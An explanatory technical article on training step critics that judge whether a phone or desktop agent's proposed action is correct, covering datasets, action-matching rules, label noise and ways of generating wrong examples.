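# Training a critic model to judge whether an agent's next step is correct

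## What a step critic does and where the idea comes from

A step critic is a model that judges each action a software agent proposes before the agent executes it. The agent operates a phone, website or desktop computer on a person's behalf. It receives an instruction in ordinary language and a screenshot, picks an action such as a tap, executes it, and repeats this with each new screenshot until it finishes the task or gives up. The critic labels each proposed action "correct" or "wrong" and gives a probability that developers can use as a score.

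Developers usually train such a critic on recordings of people doing everyday tasks on real or simulated devices. They run an agent over the recorded screens, compare each action it proposes with what the person did, and label the action correct or incorrect. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) at Xiaomi and Peking University did this in *GAIA* for agents that operate phones. Their critic, ICM ("intuitive critic model"), is the main example below.

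### The agent, the step and an example

Wang and colleagues write the agent as a function from a situation to an action:

$$\mathcal{F}(z_t, u, h) \to o_t = \{a_t, c_t\}$$

Here $z_t$ is the screenshot at step $t$, $u$ is the user's instruction and $h$ is the history of earlier actions. The output $o_t$ consists of an action type $a_t$ (click, swipe, type, open an app, go home, go back, press enter, or wait) and its arguments $c_t$, such as coordinates for a click or a direction for a swipe. Some actions, such as going back, have no arguments. Researchers also call the agent a policy when they treat it as a rule that maps situations to actions. A step is one proposed action and the situation in which the agent proposes it. A trajectory is the whole sequence of screens and actions in one attempt at a task.

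Suppose a phone with a screen 1080 pixels wide and 2400 pixels high shows the settings list, and the instruction is "turn on dark mode". The recorded action is a person's tap on the "Display" row at (540, 1210), measured in pixels from the top left corner. An agent looking at the same screen proposes tapping "Notifications" instead. A good critic, which sees the proposal but not the recorded tap, should answer "wrong".

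Both the agent and the critic are normally vision-language models, which are neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text. They generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the system picks one and adds it to the input, and the process repeats. A proposed tap is a short string of text containing an action name and two numbers. The choice of tokens can involve chance, so running the same agent eight times on the same screen may produce several different taps for a critic to choose between. Fine-tuning means further training a model that already has general abilities on examples of one job, so that the desired tokens become more probable. For a critic, the examples are steps and the desired token is the correct verdict.

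### Why judge before the action

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right nine times in ten, independently, and can never recover from a mistake, it completes 59% of five-step tasks and only 21% of fifteen-step ones. Real agents can often recover. The mistaken tap on "Notifications" is easy to undo, since the agent can go back and try another row. But recovery takes extra steps, and the agent has to notice that something has gone wrong. *AndroidFlux* (2026) tests four phone agents from the point of a first error, and all four succeeded less often than they did from a clean start on a standard benchmark. The two sets of tasks differ in size (80 and 116), so the comparison is rough.

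Other mistakes are permanent. *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was told to rename an audio file and, at the fifth step, proposed tapping the delete button. A payment to the wrong person is less serious because it may be refundable, though getting the refund takes more work. Discovering either error on the next screenshot doesn't help much.

Many earlier systems nevertheless checked actions after executing them. *Coati* (2026) divides its predecessors into those that verify candidate actions before execution and those that reflect on what happened and try to repair it. A critic that judges in advance has to guess what a button will do, and buttons are not always well labelled. *VisCritic* (2026) presents a critic that compares the screens before and after an action, and recommends checking after execution by default because the check can then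 use an actual screenshot rather than a predicted one. This is sensible for a tap in a settings list but not for a deletion, which has already happened by the time it is checked. A developer can also use both kinds of check. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) pairs a critic that judges whether a proposed action is reasonable with another that judges whether the action was correct. To validate the second critic, human annotators also looked at the next screenshot.

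A critic can also wait and judge the finished attempt instead of each step. This is easier in one respect, because the critic only has to check whether dark mode is on at the end. But a verdict on the whole attempt doesn't show which step was wrong. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *GUI-Shepherd* that such a verdict gives no credit to the good steps in a failed attempt and no penalty to the wasteful steps in a successful one. It also comes too late to prevent a mistake. A step critic avoids these problems, but its task is harder because whether a tap is correct can depend on what the agent would do next.

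### From maths problems to phones

The method comes from work on school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI observed that a language model writing out a solution has no way to correct its own mistakes, so a solution that goes wrong soon becomes unrecoverable. They therefore trained a second model, which they called a verifier, to output the probability that a solution is correct. To get training data, they fine-tuned a language model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each one by whether it reached the right final answer. For each new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This method, known as best-of-N selection, improved results about as much as making the language model thirty times larger.

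Because the labels were based only on final answers, the verifier learned to count solutions as correct even when they reached the right answer by bad reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) replaced them with labels for each step of a solution. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping after the first mistake, and produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The trained model predicts the correctness of each step as a single token. To rank whole solutions, the team multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. When choosing among 100 solutions to each problem from recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on step labels picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers. The two models had very different training sets, so the team also ran a smaller comparison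 on identical data, and step labels again gave better results. An earlier study of easier, grade-school problems had found little difference between the two kinds of label, so the advantage of judging steps seems to depend on how hard the problems are and how many labels there are.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, then simplified the machinery. Many verifiers at the time were language models converted into classifiers, with a numerical score as their only output. Zhang and colleagues left the model as a text generator and simply asked it, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability of the first word of the reply:

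$$\text{score} = P_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid \text{problem}, \text{solution}, \text{question})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the vertical bar means "given". The probability carries more information than the bare word. Two solutions may both receive a "Yes", one at 0.55 and the other at 0.98, and the score separates them. Replace the problem with an instruction, a screenshot and a history, and the solution with a proposed tap, and this is already the design of a step critic.

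Critics for device-operating agents followed in 2025. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *V-Droid*, noticed that a phone screen offers only about twenty interactive elements on average, few enough to list. Their system lists the possible actions, prompts the verifier to judge whether each is "helpful for completing the given user task", and executes the one with the highest score for "Yes". No separate agent proposes actions, so the verifier is in effect the agent. Without fine-tuning, the same 8-billion-parameter model completed no benchmark tasks in this role. Wanyan and colleagues then introduced a critic that checks another agent's proposal, writes out its reasoning and suggests a better action. They describe themselves as the first to study criticism before execution on such devices. That is fair for a critic of this kind, though V-Droid had scored actions before execution a few months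 earlier. Chen and colleagues paid for human labels on 52,000 steps and assigned one token to "positive" and another to "negative".

The analogy with mathematics is imperfect in two ways. First, a maths verifier can compare a hundred complete solutions because writing a bad one does no harm, but an agent on a live phone cannot complete a task a hundred times and keep the best attempt, so it has to choose one step at a time. Second, a line of algebra is valid or invalid whoever wrote it, whereas a tap labelled "wrong" may only be a tap that one demonstrator did not make. In the phone example, the user could also have reached dark mode by typing "dark" into the settings search box.

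### The recordings: AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey

Wang and colleagues took their recorded actions from two public datasets. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) released the first, AndroidControl, in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*. It contains 15,283 demonstrations, averaging 5.5 steps each, in 833 Android apps. Twenty annotators produced it over a year, controlling physical phones through a web page that recorded each action and the screenshot that followed. They chose the apps themselves and were told to avoid unnecessary actions. The test data include separate groups of demonstrations for apps, tasks and app categories that do not occur in the training data.

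Each AndroidControl demonstration has instructions at two levels. The annotator wrote the overall goal, for example to set an alarm for Saturday mornings at six, and then typed a short instruction before each action, such as "set the hours to 6". Researchers can give an agent only the goal (the high-level setting) or add the instruction for the current step (the low-level setting). In the dark mode example, a step instruction such as "open the display settings" leaves the agent little to do except find the row. When Wang and colleagues ran UI-TARS 1.0, an openly available agent, it chose the right action at 75.4% of steps in the low-level setting and 58.2% in the high-level one. Their critic always works from the overall goal alone, even when the agent it judges has the step instruction. This is the realistic condition, since users do not dictate each tap.

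The second dataset is GUI-Odyssey, which Lu, Shao and colleagues introduced in *GUI Odyssey* (2024). Its tasks span several apps, such as finding a recipe, saving it in a notes app and ordering the ingredients. The 7,735 demonstrations cover 201 apps on six kinds of device, including a tablet and a folding phone, and average 15.4 steps, nearly three times as many as in AndroidControl. The researchers recorded them on an Android emulator, which simulates a device in software. They wrote the instructions from templates, partly with GPT-4's help. Each demonstrator had a fixed set of apps to use, but the instructions generally did not name them, so an agent that opens a different podcast app from the demonstrator's may still be doing what the user asked.

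### Step success and task success

Papers in this area often use two different measures of an agent. Step success is the share of steps at which the agent's chosen action matches the recorded one in both type and arguments. Computing it requires only a dataset, because the agent proposes an action for a recorded screen and the action is not executed. Task success is the share of whole tasks that the agent completes in a live environment.

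*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is the usual live environment for phone agents. It has 116 tasks in 20 apps and determines success from the state of the device. If the task is to send Jane a message, a program checks the phone's database for the message, regardless of the steps the agent took. Rawles and colleagues built it partly because they considered step-by-step comparison with a demonstration misleading, because there are often several good routes and a live agent can correct its own mistakes. OSWorld is a similar environment for desktop computers, with 369 tasks. Its programs can award partial scores, but *PACT* (2026) counts only a full score as success.

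Step success is easy to measure and reproduce, and most of the evidence for ICM relies on it. It is weaker evidence about how well the critic handles irreversible actions, which are the reason for using one, because no action on a recorded screen is irreversible.

Agents have improved since much of this work began. The best agent in the original AndroidWorld study completed 30.6% of the tasks, while people completed 80%. In the runs for *AndroidFlux*, the agent MobileRun completed 81.9%. On OSWorld, *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports 83.4% for Claude Opus 5, but still lists misplaced clicks among the characteristic failures of current models. The agents in the critic experiments are mostly weaker, which gives a critic more mistakes to catch. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which Chen and colleagues set out to improve, began at 32.8% on AndroidWorld.

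### GAIA's procedure

Wang and colleagues ran two versions of the agent UI-TARS on the training portions of AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey. At each recorded screen the agent proposed an action, which they labelled correct if a matching rule showed it was close enough to the recorded action, and wrong otherwise. They kept roughly equal numbers of correct and wrong actions, about 270,000 in all. They then trained their critic, ICM, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a general vision-language model, to answer with one word, correct or wrong, when given the screenshot, the overall goal, the history and the proposed action. To guide an agent with ICM, they had the agent propose eight candidate actions at a step, discarded those ICM judged wrong, and selected the remaining one with the highest probability of being correct. If ICM rejected all eight, they used the first. They then collected the actions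 agents chose under ICM's guidance, labelled them in the same way, added about 80,000 of them to the training data and trained a second critic, ICM-r2. They tested both critics on the agents that had supplied the training actions and on others, including GPT-4o.

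## Turning recorded trajectories into correct and wrong labels

Wang and colleagues use a program to label each action an agent proposes by comparing it with the recorded one, so nobody has to check each result. The program must first convert both actions to a common format. A finger moving up the screen scrolls the page down, so one system may record "swipe up" where another records "scroll down", and comparing the names directly would label correct scrolls as wrong. Coordinates also need a common scale, because some systems count pixels and others use fractions of the screen.

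### The matching rules

Wang and colleagues use a different test for each type of action:

| Action | Counts as correct when |
|---|---|
| Click | the tap is within 14% "screen distance" of the recorded tap |
| Swipe | the direction is the same |
| Type | the text is the same after normalisation (ignoring capital letters, for example) |
| Open an app | the app's name is the same after normalisation |
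| Home, back, enter, wait | the recorded action is the same one |

Researchers first used rules like these to score agents. Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Android in the Wild*, had 715,000 recorded demonstrations and wanted to test agents without a person watching every run. They compared the agents' actions with the recorded ones instead, and accepted that this was less accurate. Lu and colleagues adapted the method for GUI-Odyssey, and Wang and colleagues followed the datasets' protocols when they labelled steps for their critic. Matching mistakes matter more in training labels, because the critic learns them, whereas in scoring they only make an agent's percentage slightly inaccurate.

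Some versions are very forgiving. In the *action matching* code that other developers adapted from *Android in the Wild*, two swipes match if both are mainly vertical or both mainly horizontal, so scrolling up counts as scrolling down. Any two typing actions also match, whatever the text. Lu and colleagues compare typed text using edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, relative to length) with a threshold of 0.5. "8:00" therefore matches "6:00", since only one character in four differs, and an alarm set two hours late would count as correct. Wang and colleagues' test for typed text is stricter if "matching" means that the normalised texts must be identical.

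### How much of the screen counts as correct

Wang and colleagues sampled 300 steps that their program had labelled wrong, and 64% were clicks, so the click rule matters most. In the settings example, the recorded tap on "Display" is at (540, 1210) on a 1080 by 2400 pixel screen. Suppose the rows are about 200 pixels tall and the agent taps "Notifications" at (540, 1500). The two taps are 290 pixels apart, which is 12.1% of the screen's height and within the 14% tolerance. The program therefore labels the agent's tap "correct" even though it opens the wrong page.

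How large an area passes depends on what "14% screen distance" means. One reading first expresses each coordinate as a fraction of the screen's width $W$ or height $H$. A tap at $(x, y)$ then matches a recorded tap at $(x^*, y^*)$ if

$$\left(\frac{x-x^*}{W}\right)^2+\left(\frac{y-y^*}{H}\right)^2\le 0.14^2$$

On the phone in the example, this is an ellipse that extends 151 pixels left and right of the recorded tap and 336 pixels above and below it. It covers $\pi \times 0.14^2$, or about 6%, of any screen, or less if the tap is so close to an edge that part of the ellipse falls off the screen.

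The other reading takes 14% of the screen's diagonal. The diagonal here is 2,632 pixels, so the circle has a radius of 368 pixels and an area of about 16% of the screen. Both readings accept the "Notifications" tap as close enough, but they disagree about a tap at (860, 1210), towards the right-hand end of the "Display" row. That tap is 320 pixels from the recorded one, which is close enough under the diagonal reading. Under the first reading it is "wrong", because 320 pixels is 30% of the screen's width.

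The first reading is probably right for GAIA. In *action matching*, the program computes the straight-line distance between coordinates that run from 0 to 1 and compares it with 0.14. Lu and colleagues also specify a 14% screen distance and cite *Android in the Wild* as their model. Even 6% of the screen is a generous target, though. A wrong tap at a random point would pass about one time in sixteen, but agents' wrong taps tend to land on buttons, and it is easy to pick a button next to the correct one. On a crowded list, the rule probably lets through far more than 6% of wrong taps.

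The original rule in *Android in the Wild* also counts two taps as the same if both fall inside the box around one detected piece of text or icon, after the program enlarges the box to 240% of its size. This can accept a good tap that lands far from the recorded one on a wide button. It doesn't change the result for the "Notifications" tap, because two taps match if they pass either test.

### Valid actions that count as wrong

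The opposite error is to label a valid action as wrong because the demonstrator took another route. For example, the settings search box also leads to dark mode, but the program labels a tap on it as wrong because it is far from "Display", which the demonstrator tapped.

Wang and colleagues found a case of this in their own results. Many apps have a Back icon at the top of the screen, Android also has a system-wide Back action, and either will often take the user to the previous page. In one test example, ICM chose the one that the demonstrator had not used, and the benchmark counted the step as a failure. Wang and colleagues accept that the action was not inherently incorrect. ICM-r2, their second critic, chose the action that matched the recording, which improved the score but would have made no noticeable difference to the user.

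Rawles and colleagues had already used the two Back buttons to explain why people gave their agent higher marks than the matching rule did. People watched one agent attempt tasks in Google apps, with an average of 86.5 attempts per test condition, and marked an attempt as failed if any action was incorrect. The agent completed more tasks by this standard than by automatic matching, so Rawles and colleagues treat the automatic score as a lower bound on success. In that experiment, the rule's excessive strictness affected the score more than its excessive leniency did. The balance might differ for GAIA, which has other apps and agents, but the large ellipse should not be the only concern.

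Longer tasks create more opportunities for such disagreements. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded only one sequence for each task, although people could do many of the tasks in several ways. Opening apps accounted for 13% of the wrong steps in Wang and colleagues' sample of 300. Some of those apps may have been reasonable choices, but a breakdown by action type doesn't show how many.

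### What label errors do to the score

A critic trained with cross-entropy learns, roughly, to give each kind of step a score equal to the share of such steps that have the label "correct" in its training data. Let $p$ be the share that really are correct. Let $a$ be the share of wrong steps that the program labels correct, and $b$ the share of correct steps that it labels wrong. The critic then learns the score

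$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

If a kind of step is correct half the time, its ideal score is 0.50. The score rises to 0.55 if the program labels 10% of wrong steps correct and makes no other errors, and falls to 0.40 if it instead labels 20% of correct steps wrong. With both errors, the score is 0.45, while a step that is certainly right gets only 0.80 and one that is certainly wrong gets 0.10.

This would be tolerable if the error rates were the same for every kind of step. The scores would span a narrower range but keep the same order, so a developer choosing the best of eight candidates would still choose the same one. Only the effective cut-off would change, since rejecting every step that scores below 0.50 would mean rejecting every step with less than a 57% chance of being correct.

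In practice the errors concentrate on particular steps, and then the order can change. Suppose that nine demonstrators in ten reach dark mode through "Display" and one uses the search box. (Balancing the numbers of correct and wrong examples, as Wang and colleagues do, would change the scores below but not their order.)

| Proposed tap | Is it a good step? | Score the critic learns |
|---|---|---|
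| "Display" | yes | 0.9 |
| "Notifications", 290 pixels away | no | 0.9 |
| Search box | yes | 0.1 |

The wrong tap scores the same as the best one and much higher than a valid alternative. This is close to the worst case, since buttons on other screens are farther apart. A critic that has seen many such screens may also learn to read the text under the tap, which would lower its score for "Notifications". The score for the search box probably won't improve in this way if, on every screen, most demonstrators avoid searching.

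A test set labeled with the same matching rule won't expose these errors, because a critic that has learned the rule's mistakes is scored as correct when it repeats them.

### Better labels and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to have people label the steps. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a test set called OS-Critic Bench, for which human experts judged each proposed action. The experts could accept an action that differed from the recording if it was a valid step towards the goal. This handles both the neighbouring row and the search box, but the set has only 738 steps. If a judgment takes 30 seconds, labelling GAIA's 270,000 steps would take 2,250 hours, or more than a year of one person's full-time work. Human labelling is therefore more practical for a test set than for training data.

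Asking a model to label the steps instead is cheap, but the evidence so far is discouraging. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 62.2% of the steps in OS-Critic Bench, and GPT-5 on 68.2%. Wu and colleagues also trained two critics, each on 50,000 correct steps and 50,000 wrong ones. GPT-4o had identified the wrong steps for one critic, and Wu and colleagues had constructed them by rule for the other. The critic trained on GPT-4o's labels reached 55.4% accuracy and the other reached 60.0%, compared with 58.3% for the same model before training. Wu and colleagues blame noise in GPT-4o's labels, which is plausible, but the two sets also contained different kinds of mistakes, so label quality may not explain the whole gap. Newer models may well label steps more accurately.

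#### Matching to the element under the tap

A simpler fix for clicks is to shrink the tolerance. At 4% instead of 14%, the ellipse in the example reaches 96 pixels up and down and 43 pixels to either side. This correctly rules out the "Notifications" tap, but it also rules out a correct tap at (600, 1210), which is on the "Display" row and only 60 pixels from the recorded tap.

A better test is whether both taps hit the same button, which requires knowing where the buttons are. Android keeps a list of the elements on the screen, called the accessibility tree, mainly for tools such as screen readers, and AndroidControl includes these trees with its recordings. But Rawles and colleagues note that the trees are often of poor quality and omit the contents of web pages shown inside apps. A developer can instead use a model to detect elements from the screenshot, though the model also makes errors.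 Wu and colleagues combined the two methods when they constructed taps on wrong elements, keeping a detected element only if it overlapped closely with one in the tree.

Dai and colleagues don't need to measure distances. V-Droid chooses from a list of possible actions built from the accessibility tree, so a proposal such as "click Display" either matches the labelled action or doesn't. But this makes the problem of alternative routes worse. V-Droid considers about 50 actions per step on average, and training treats one as correct and the rest as wrong. If the search box is on the list, clicking it counts as wrong whenever the labelled action is "click Display".

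#### Sharing the work between people and a critic

Dai and colleagues also developed a way to reduce the human time each task needed. In the first round, people chose the correct action at every step from V-Droid's list, which took about four minutes per task and five hours in total. This produced 9,000 training pairs, each containing the correct action and one rejected action from the same step. After Dai and colleagues trained the verifier on these pairs, it carried out new tasks itself on simulated phones in later rounds, and people stepped in where it seemed likely to be wrong.

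To find those places, Dai and colleagues compute the entropy of the scores at each step. Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread over the possible actions:

$$\mathcal{E} = -\sum_i s_i \log s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the score of action $i$. Suppose there are four actions and their scores add up to one. Scores of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 give an entropy of 0.29, while 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.19. In the second case the verifier has no clear favourite. When the entropy is above a threshold, a person reviews the steps around that point and supplies the right action where necessary, and the agent then carries on until it completes the task.

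The dataset grew from 9,000 pairs to 27,000, 55,000 and then 110,000 in four rounds, and the average human time fell to about one minute per task. V-Droid's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 15.0% to 59.5% over the same rounds. The 110,000 figure is not comparable with GAIA's 270,000, because each step yields one pair for every rejected action. At about 50 actions per step, 110,000 pairs represent only about 2,200 steps.

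Dai and colleagues checked how well entropy identified mistakes from the second round on. For this check they called the half of the steps with lower entropy "confident" and the other half "doubtful":

| Round | Pairs | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Doubtful, wrong | Doubtful, right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27,000 | 11% | 39% | 40% | 10% | 51% |
| 3 | 55,000 | 42% | 8% | 34% | 16% | 76% |
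| 4 | 110,000 | 40% | 10% | 31% | 19% | 71% |

Accuracy here is the share of steps on which the verifier was either confident and right or doubtful and wrong. In the second round it was no better than chance, so people could not yet rely on the verifier to find its own mistakes. Accuracy reached 76% in the third round, which made the verifier much more useful, but fell to 71% in the fourth even though the data had doubled. In that fourth round, the verifier was confident about half of the steps and wrong about a fifth of those. A developer who had people review only the doubtful half would leave those errors in the data. Dai and colleagues say they used a conservative threshold when collecting labels, which should catch more of these errors but takes more human time.

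Entropy also doesn't show whether the verifier spread its scores because it couldn't identify a good action or because "Display" and the search box are both good choices. A reviewer can tell the difference, but the training format still allows only one correct action.

### Why the outcome of the task is a poor label

Wu and colleagues reject a much easier way to label steps, which is to let an agent attempt whole tasks, check whether each attempt succeeded, and give every step the same label as its attempt. They consider this highly unreliable because the outcome of a whole attempt doesn't show which steps were good.

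The effect is severe on long tasks. Suppose the same agent, which gets each step right nine times in ten and can't recover from mistakes, attempts a fifteen-step task. A correct step gets the label "correct" only if the other fourteen steps are also right, which happens 23% of the time ($0.9^{14}$). The program would therefore label 77% of correct steps "wrong", and a critic trained on these labels would give a correct step a score of about 0.23.

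If the agent can recover, labelling steps by the task's outcome can also mark a wrong step as correct. An agent that opens "Notifications", goes back and then turns on dark mode has succeeded, so its pointless first tap becomes a "correct" example. Matching against a recording has its own faults, but it handles this case better if the tap lies outside the tolerance, because the label depends on the step itself.

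### "Correct" does not mean "safe"

These rules label an action "correct" if it matches what a particular demonstrator did, within the tolerance. Such an action is often safe too, but the procedure doesn't check for safety. If demonstrators routinely tap "Allow" when an app requests their location, the critic learns that "Allow" is correct.

The label "wrong" also doesn't reflect an action's consequences. Opening the wrong settings page and deleting a file by mistake get the same label, and training gives them equal weight. Sometimes the program even labels a dangerous action correct. For example, if the instruction is to rename a file and "Delete" is 150 pixels below "Rename" in a menu, a tap on "Delete" passes because it is well inside the ellipse.

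The recordings also contain few serious mistakes. Lu and colleagues note that demonstrators using a simulated phone could not make real payments. If a critic is trained on GUI-Odyssey, its training data may include an agent tapping the wrong button in a shopping app, but no completed payment to compare an agent's payment with.

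## Collecting the wrong steps a critic must learn from

Recorded demonstrations contain very few mistakes, because the people who made them were trying to complete the tasks. A critic trained only on their actions would see only the label "correct" and could fit the data perfectly by giving that answer every time. Developers therefore have to find or make wrong steps, known as negatives. Wu and colleagues consider the shortage of good negatives a central bottleneck in training critics. Developers can collect mistakes from real agents, alter correct actions by rule, ask a model to invent mistakes, or count every action available on the screen except the recorded one as wrong.

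### Mistakes sampled from agents

Wang and colleagues took their wrong steps from UI-TARS 1.0 and 1.5. Their first dataset has 133,600 correct steps and 136,700 wrong ones, split almost evenly between AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey.

These mistakes occur in roughly the proportions in which the agents make them. In the sample of 300 negatives, 64% are clicks, 9% are swipes and 4% are typing. A critic trained on this mixture learns mostly to tell good clicks from bad ones, and bad clicks are most of the errors it will need to catch from these agents. The mistakes are also plausible. An agent looking for dark mode might click "Wallpaper" because that also concerns the phone's appearance, but a program that picks a random point on the screen would rarely make such a plausible mistake.

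Sampling has two gaps, however. First, Wang and colleagues' list of action types has no action for declaring a task finished, so ICM gets no examples of an agent stopping too soon. Second, the data includes only screens that a demonstrator reached. If the agent taps "Notifications" by mistake, the next example still shows the "Display" page that the demonstrator opened. The critic is never trained on the "Notifications" page with the task unfinished, so it doesn't learn that going back would be correct there.

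Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to fill both gaps in *UI-Genie* by building a dataset of 517,000 examples for a phone critic, using several methods. In one, which resembles GAIA's, they trained an agent on three sets of demonstrations, sampled its actions and checked them against the recorded ones. Their rule for clicks is stricter than GAIA's because the tap has to fall inside the box around the correct element. It would label the tap on "Notifications" wrong, whereas the 14% tolerance accepts it.

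Xiao and colleagues then collected 59,000 of the examples by letting the agent explore simulated phones. At each step the agent proposed ten actions, the critic scored them, and the system continued the five most promising partial attempts. If an attempt succeeded, they labelled all its steps correct. If it failed, they started five new attempts from each intermediate step and labelled the step correct if any of the five completed the task.

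This method reaches screens that no demonstrator visited, but its labels record whether the agent could still finish the task. As with other labels based on outcomes, a wrong tap can therefore be labeled "correct" if the agent recovers. The labels also depend on chance. If the agent would finish the task from a certain point one time in five, all five attempts fail 33% of the time ($0.8^5$), and a good step is labeled "wrong".

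### Mistakes built by rule

A program can make wrong examples from correct ones without running an agent. *GUI-Actor* (2025) describes a simple way to do this for a model that checks clicks. It uses screenshots in which each element has a written description and a bounding box. For a correct example, the program draws a red circle at the centre of the element that matches the description. For a wrong one, it draws the circle at the centre of another element or at a random point outside the correct box. If the description is "Display settings", the wrong circle might land on "Battery" or in an empty margin. This produced 730,000 examples, half of them wrong, from phones, websites and desktops.

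After training on these examples, the checker raised the share of clicks that landed on the right element from 40.7% to 44.2% on a test using professional desktop software. But each description in the data already says which element to click, so the checker only learns to judge whether a tap hits that element, such as "Display". A step critic also has to judge whether "Display" is where an agent should go to turn on dark mode.

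Xiao and colleagues used rules to damage whole successful attempts. Their program cuts an attempt short, replaces part of it with actions from another task in the same app, or adds unnecessary steps after the task is complete. For example, it might end the dark mode task on the "Display" page, before the agent touches the switch. Their critic judges "task complete" like any other action, so this shortened attempt gives it an example of an agent wrongly declaring success.

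Wu and colleagues began with four weaknesses they had seen in agents and wrote rules to imitate each one:

| Error type | How the program makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation failure | Types before selecting the text field, repeats a click, or scrolls when the page can go no further | The agent types "dark" before tapping the search box |
| Poor recovery from an error | Switches to a screen from another recording that passed through a similar screen, and treats every action except "back" as wrong | The agent is on the "Notifications" page and taps where the dark mode switch would have been |
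| Mistimed termination | Adds actions after the task is complete, or declares an unfinished task complete | The agent stops on the "Display" page with dark mode still off |
| Wrong element | Moves the click to another element | The agent taps "Battery" instead of "Display" |

The recovery and termination rules supply the kinds of mistake that GAIA's recorded screens lack. Wu and colleagues applied the rules to seven public datasets and obtained 150,667 wrong steps to go with 162,760 correct ones. About 58% of the data come from phones, 23% from desktops and 19% from websites. GPT-4o then wrote an explanation for each example. They gave it the action and, for wrong steps, the type and cause of the error. They discarded any example where GPT-4o's verdict contradicted the label. This probably removed some correct steps mislabelled as wrong, but it may also have removed real mistakes too subtle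 for GPT-4o to detect.

Some mislabeled negatives are hard to avoid, because an altered action can still be correct. A second tap on a plus button is necessary if the user wants two tickets. Typing without first tapping the text field works if the field is already active. When the program moves a click from "Display" to another element, the new target might be the settings search box, which is also a valid route.

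The rule for choosing wrong elements also affects how difficult the negatives are. The program divides the screen into quarters and takes at most one wrong element from each. This varies the wrong taps, but no more than one can be in the same quarter as the correct element. On a settings list, an agent that taps inaccurately is more likely to hit the row above or below than a distant element. Training on errors spread across the screen gives the critic fewer examples of these near misses.

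### Mistakes written by a model

A rule changes an action regardless of what the agent was trying to do. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model to turn correct actions into wrong ones. The model receives the user's instruction, the earlier actions, the screenshot, the correct action and a list of 12 types of common agent errors. It picks the type that best fits the situation and rewrites the action to contain that error.

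One type of wrong step is a click meant for the right button that lands on empty space beside it. Another is typing into a search field without selecting it first, and a third is trying to use a button that isn't on the screen. In the dark mode task, the model might detect that the settings list has no "Appearance" row and write an action that taps one anyway. A program that only moves clicks between real elements could not produce this mistake.

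The model can also write an "error" that is actually a reasonable action, so Lee and colleagues used a second model to filter the results. In a human study, this filter agreed with the human consensus 76.6% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be good examples that the filter threw away, so the disagreement rate is not the share of wrong labels among the examples it kept, but many of those labels could still be wrong. Both models belong to the Qwen3-VL family, so they may make errors on the same screens.

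The final dataset has 32,000 examples of correct and flawed actions with explanations, and there is some evidence that critics can learn from it. When Lee and colleagues used only the error-checking part of their critic, Gemini-3-Flash's success rate on a set of web tasks rose from about 30% to 35%. They didn't test flawed actions from another source for comparison, so the gain can't be attributed to how they made the mistakes. They acknowledge that their list of failure types will need to grow as interfaces and agents change. The model that writes the flawed examples has no instruction to include a new type of failure until someone adds it to the list.

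### Every other action on the screen

Dai and colleagues get their negative examples from V-Droid's list of possible actions, counting every action except the labelled one as wrong. They estimate that 100 recorded tasks yield about 55,000 training examples this way.

Most of these negatives are easy to recognize as wrong. When the task is to turn on dark mode, they include tapping "Battery", tapping "Storage" and returning to the home screen, which few agents would propose. V-Droid still needs such examples because its verifier scores the whole list, with no separate agent to filter out implausible actions first. A high score for just one of them is enough to send V-Droid to the wrong screen. A critic that only judges another agent's proposals needs these examples less, and would benefit more from additional examples of wrong taps that agents are likely to propose.

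Dai and colleagues also wanted V-Droid to recover from mistakes. On the screen that followed a wrong action, they labelled the action that would undo it as correct and all the others as incorrect. After a wrong tap, for instance, the correct action is usually to go back, and after typing the wrong text it is to clear the field.

Dai and colleagues could have made a huge number of recovery examples, since on a screen with 50 available actions, one continues the recorded path and the other 49 leave it. But when they used too many, the verifier collapsed into choosing "back" repeatedly, probably because "back" is the right answer on so many recovery screens that the verifier can learn to favour it without checking whether anything has gone wrong. So they sampled the error screens at random and limited recovery examples to about 2.5% of the training set, or roughly 2,750 of the 110,000 pairs.

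Wu and colleagues' recovery rule could also teach a critic to approve "back" too readily, because it treats "back" as the only acceptable action on an unexpected screen. Developers who use either method should check how often their critic approves of "back" on screens where nothing is wrong.

### Rule-made mistakes compared with real ones

Wang and colleagues argue that errors generated by rules don't reflect how agents behave, so they teach a critic the wrong distinctions. They criticise *GUI-Actor* for using random click locations and *UI-Genie* for truncating attempts and swapping in actions from other tasks. The criticism is only partly fair, because *GUI-Actor* also places clicks on other real elements and *UI-Genie* also samples an agent's own mistakes.

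The paper supports its argument by comparing the two critics on AndroidControl, but the comparison provides little evidence about wrong steps generated by rules, because both critics had trained on real agents' mistakes. ICM raised the step success of the general model Qwen2.5-VL 7B by 2.8 percentage points when choosing among eight candidates, while UI-Genie's critic raised it by 0.3 points when choosing among ten. These figures also come from different test set-ups, in which the same model started at 60.6% and 64.9%.

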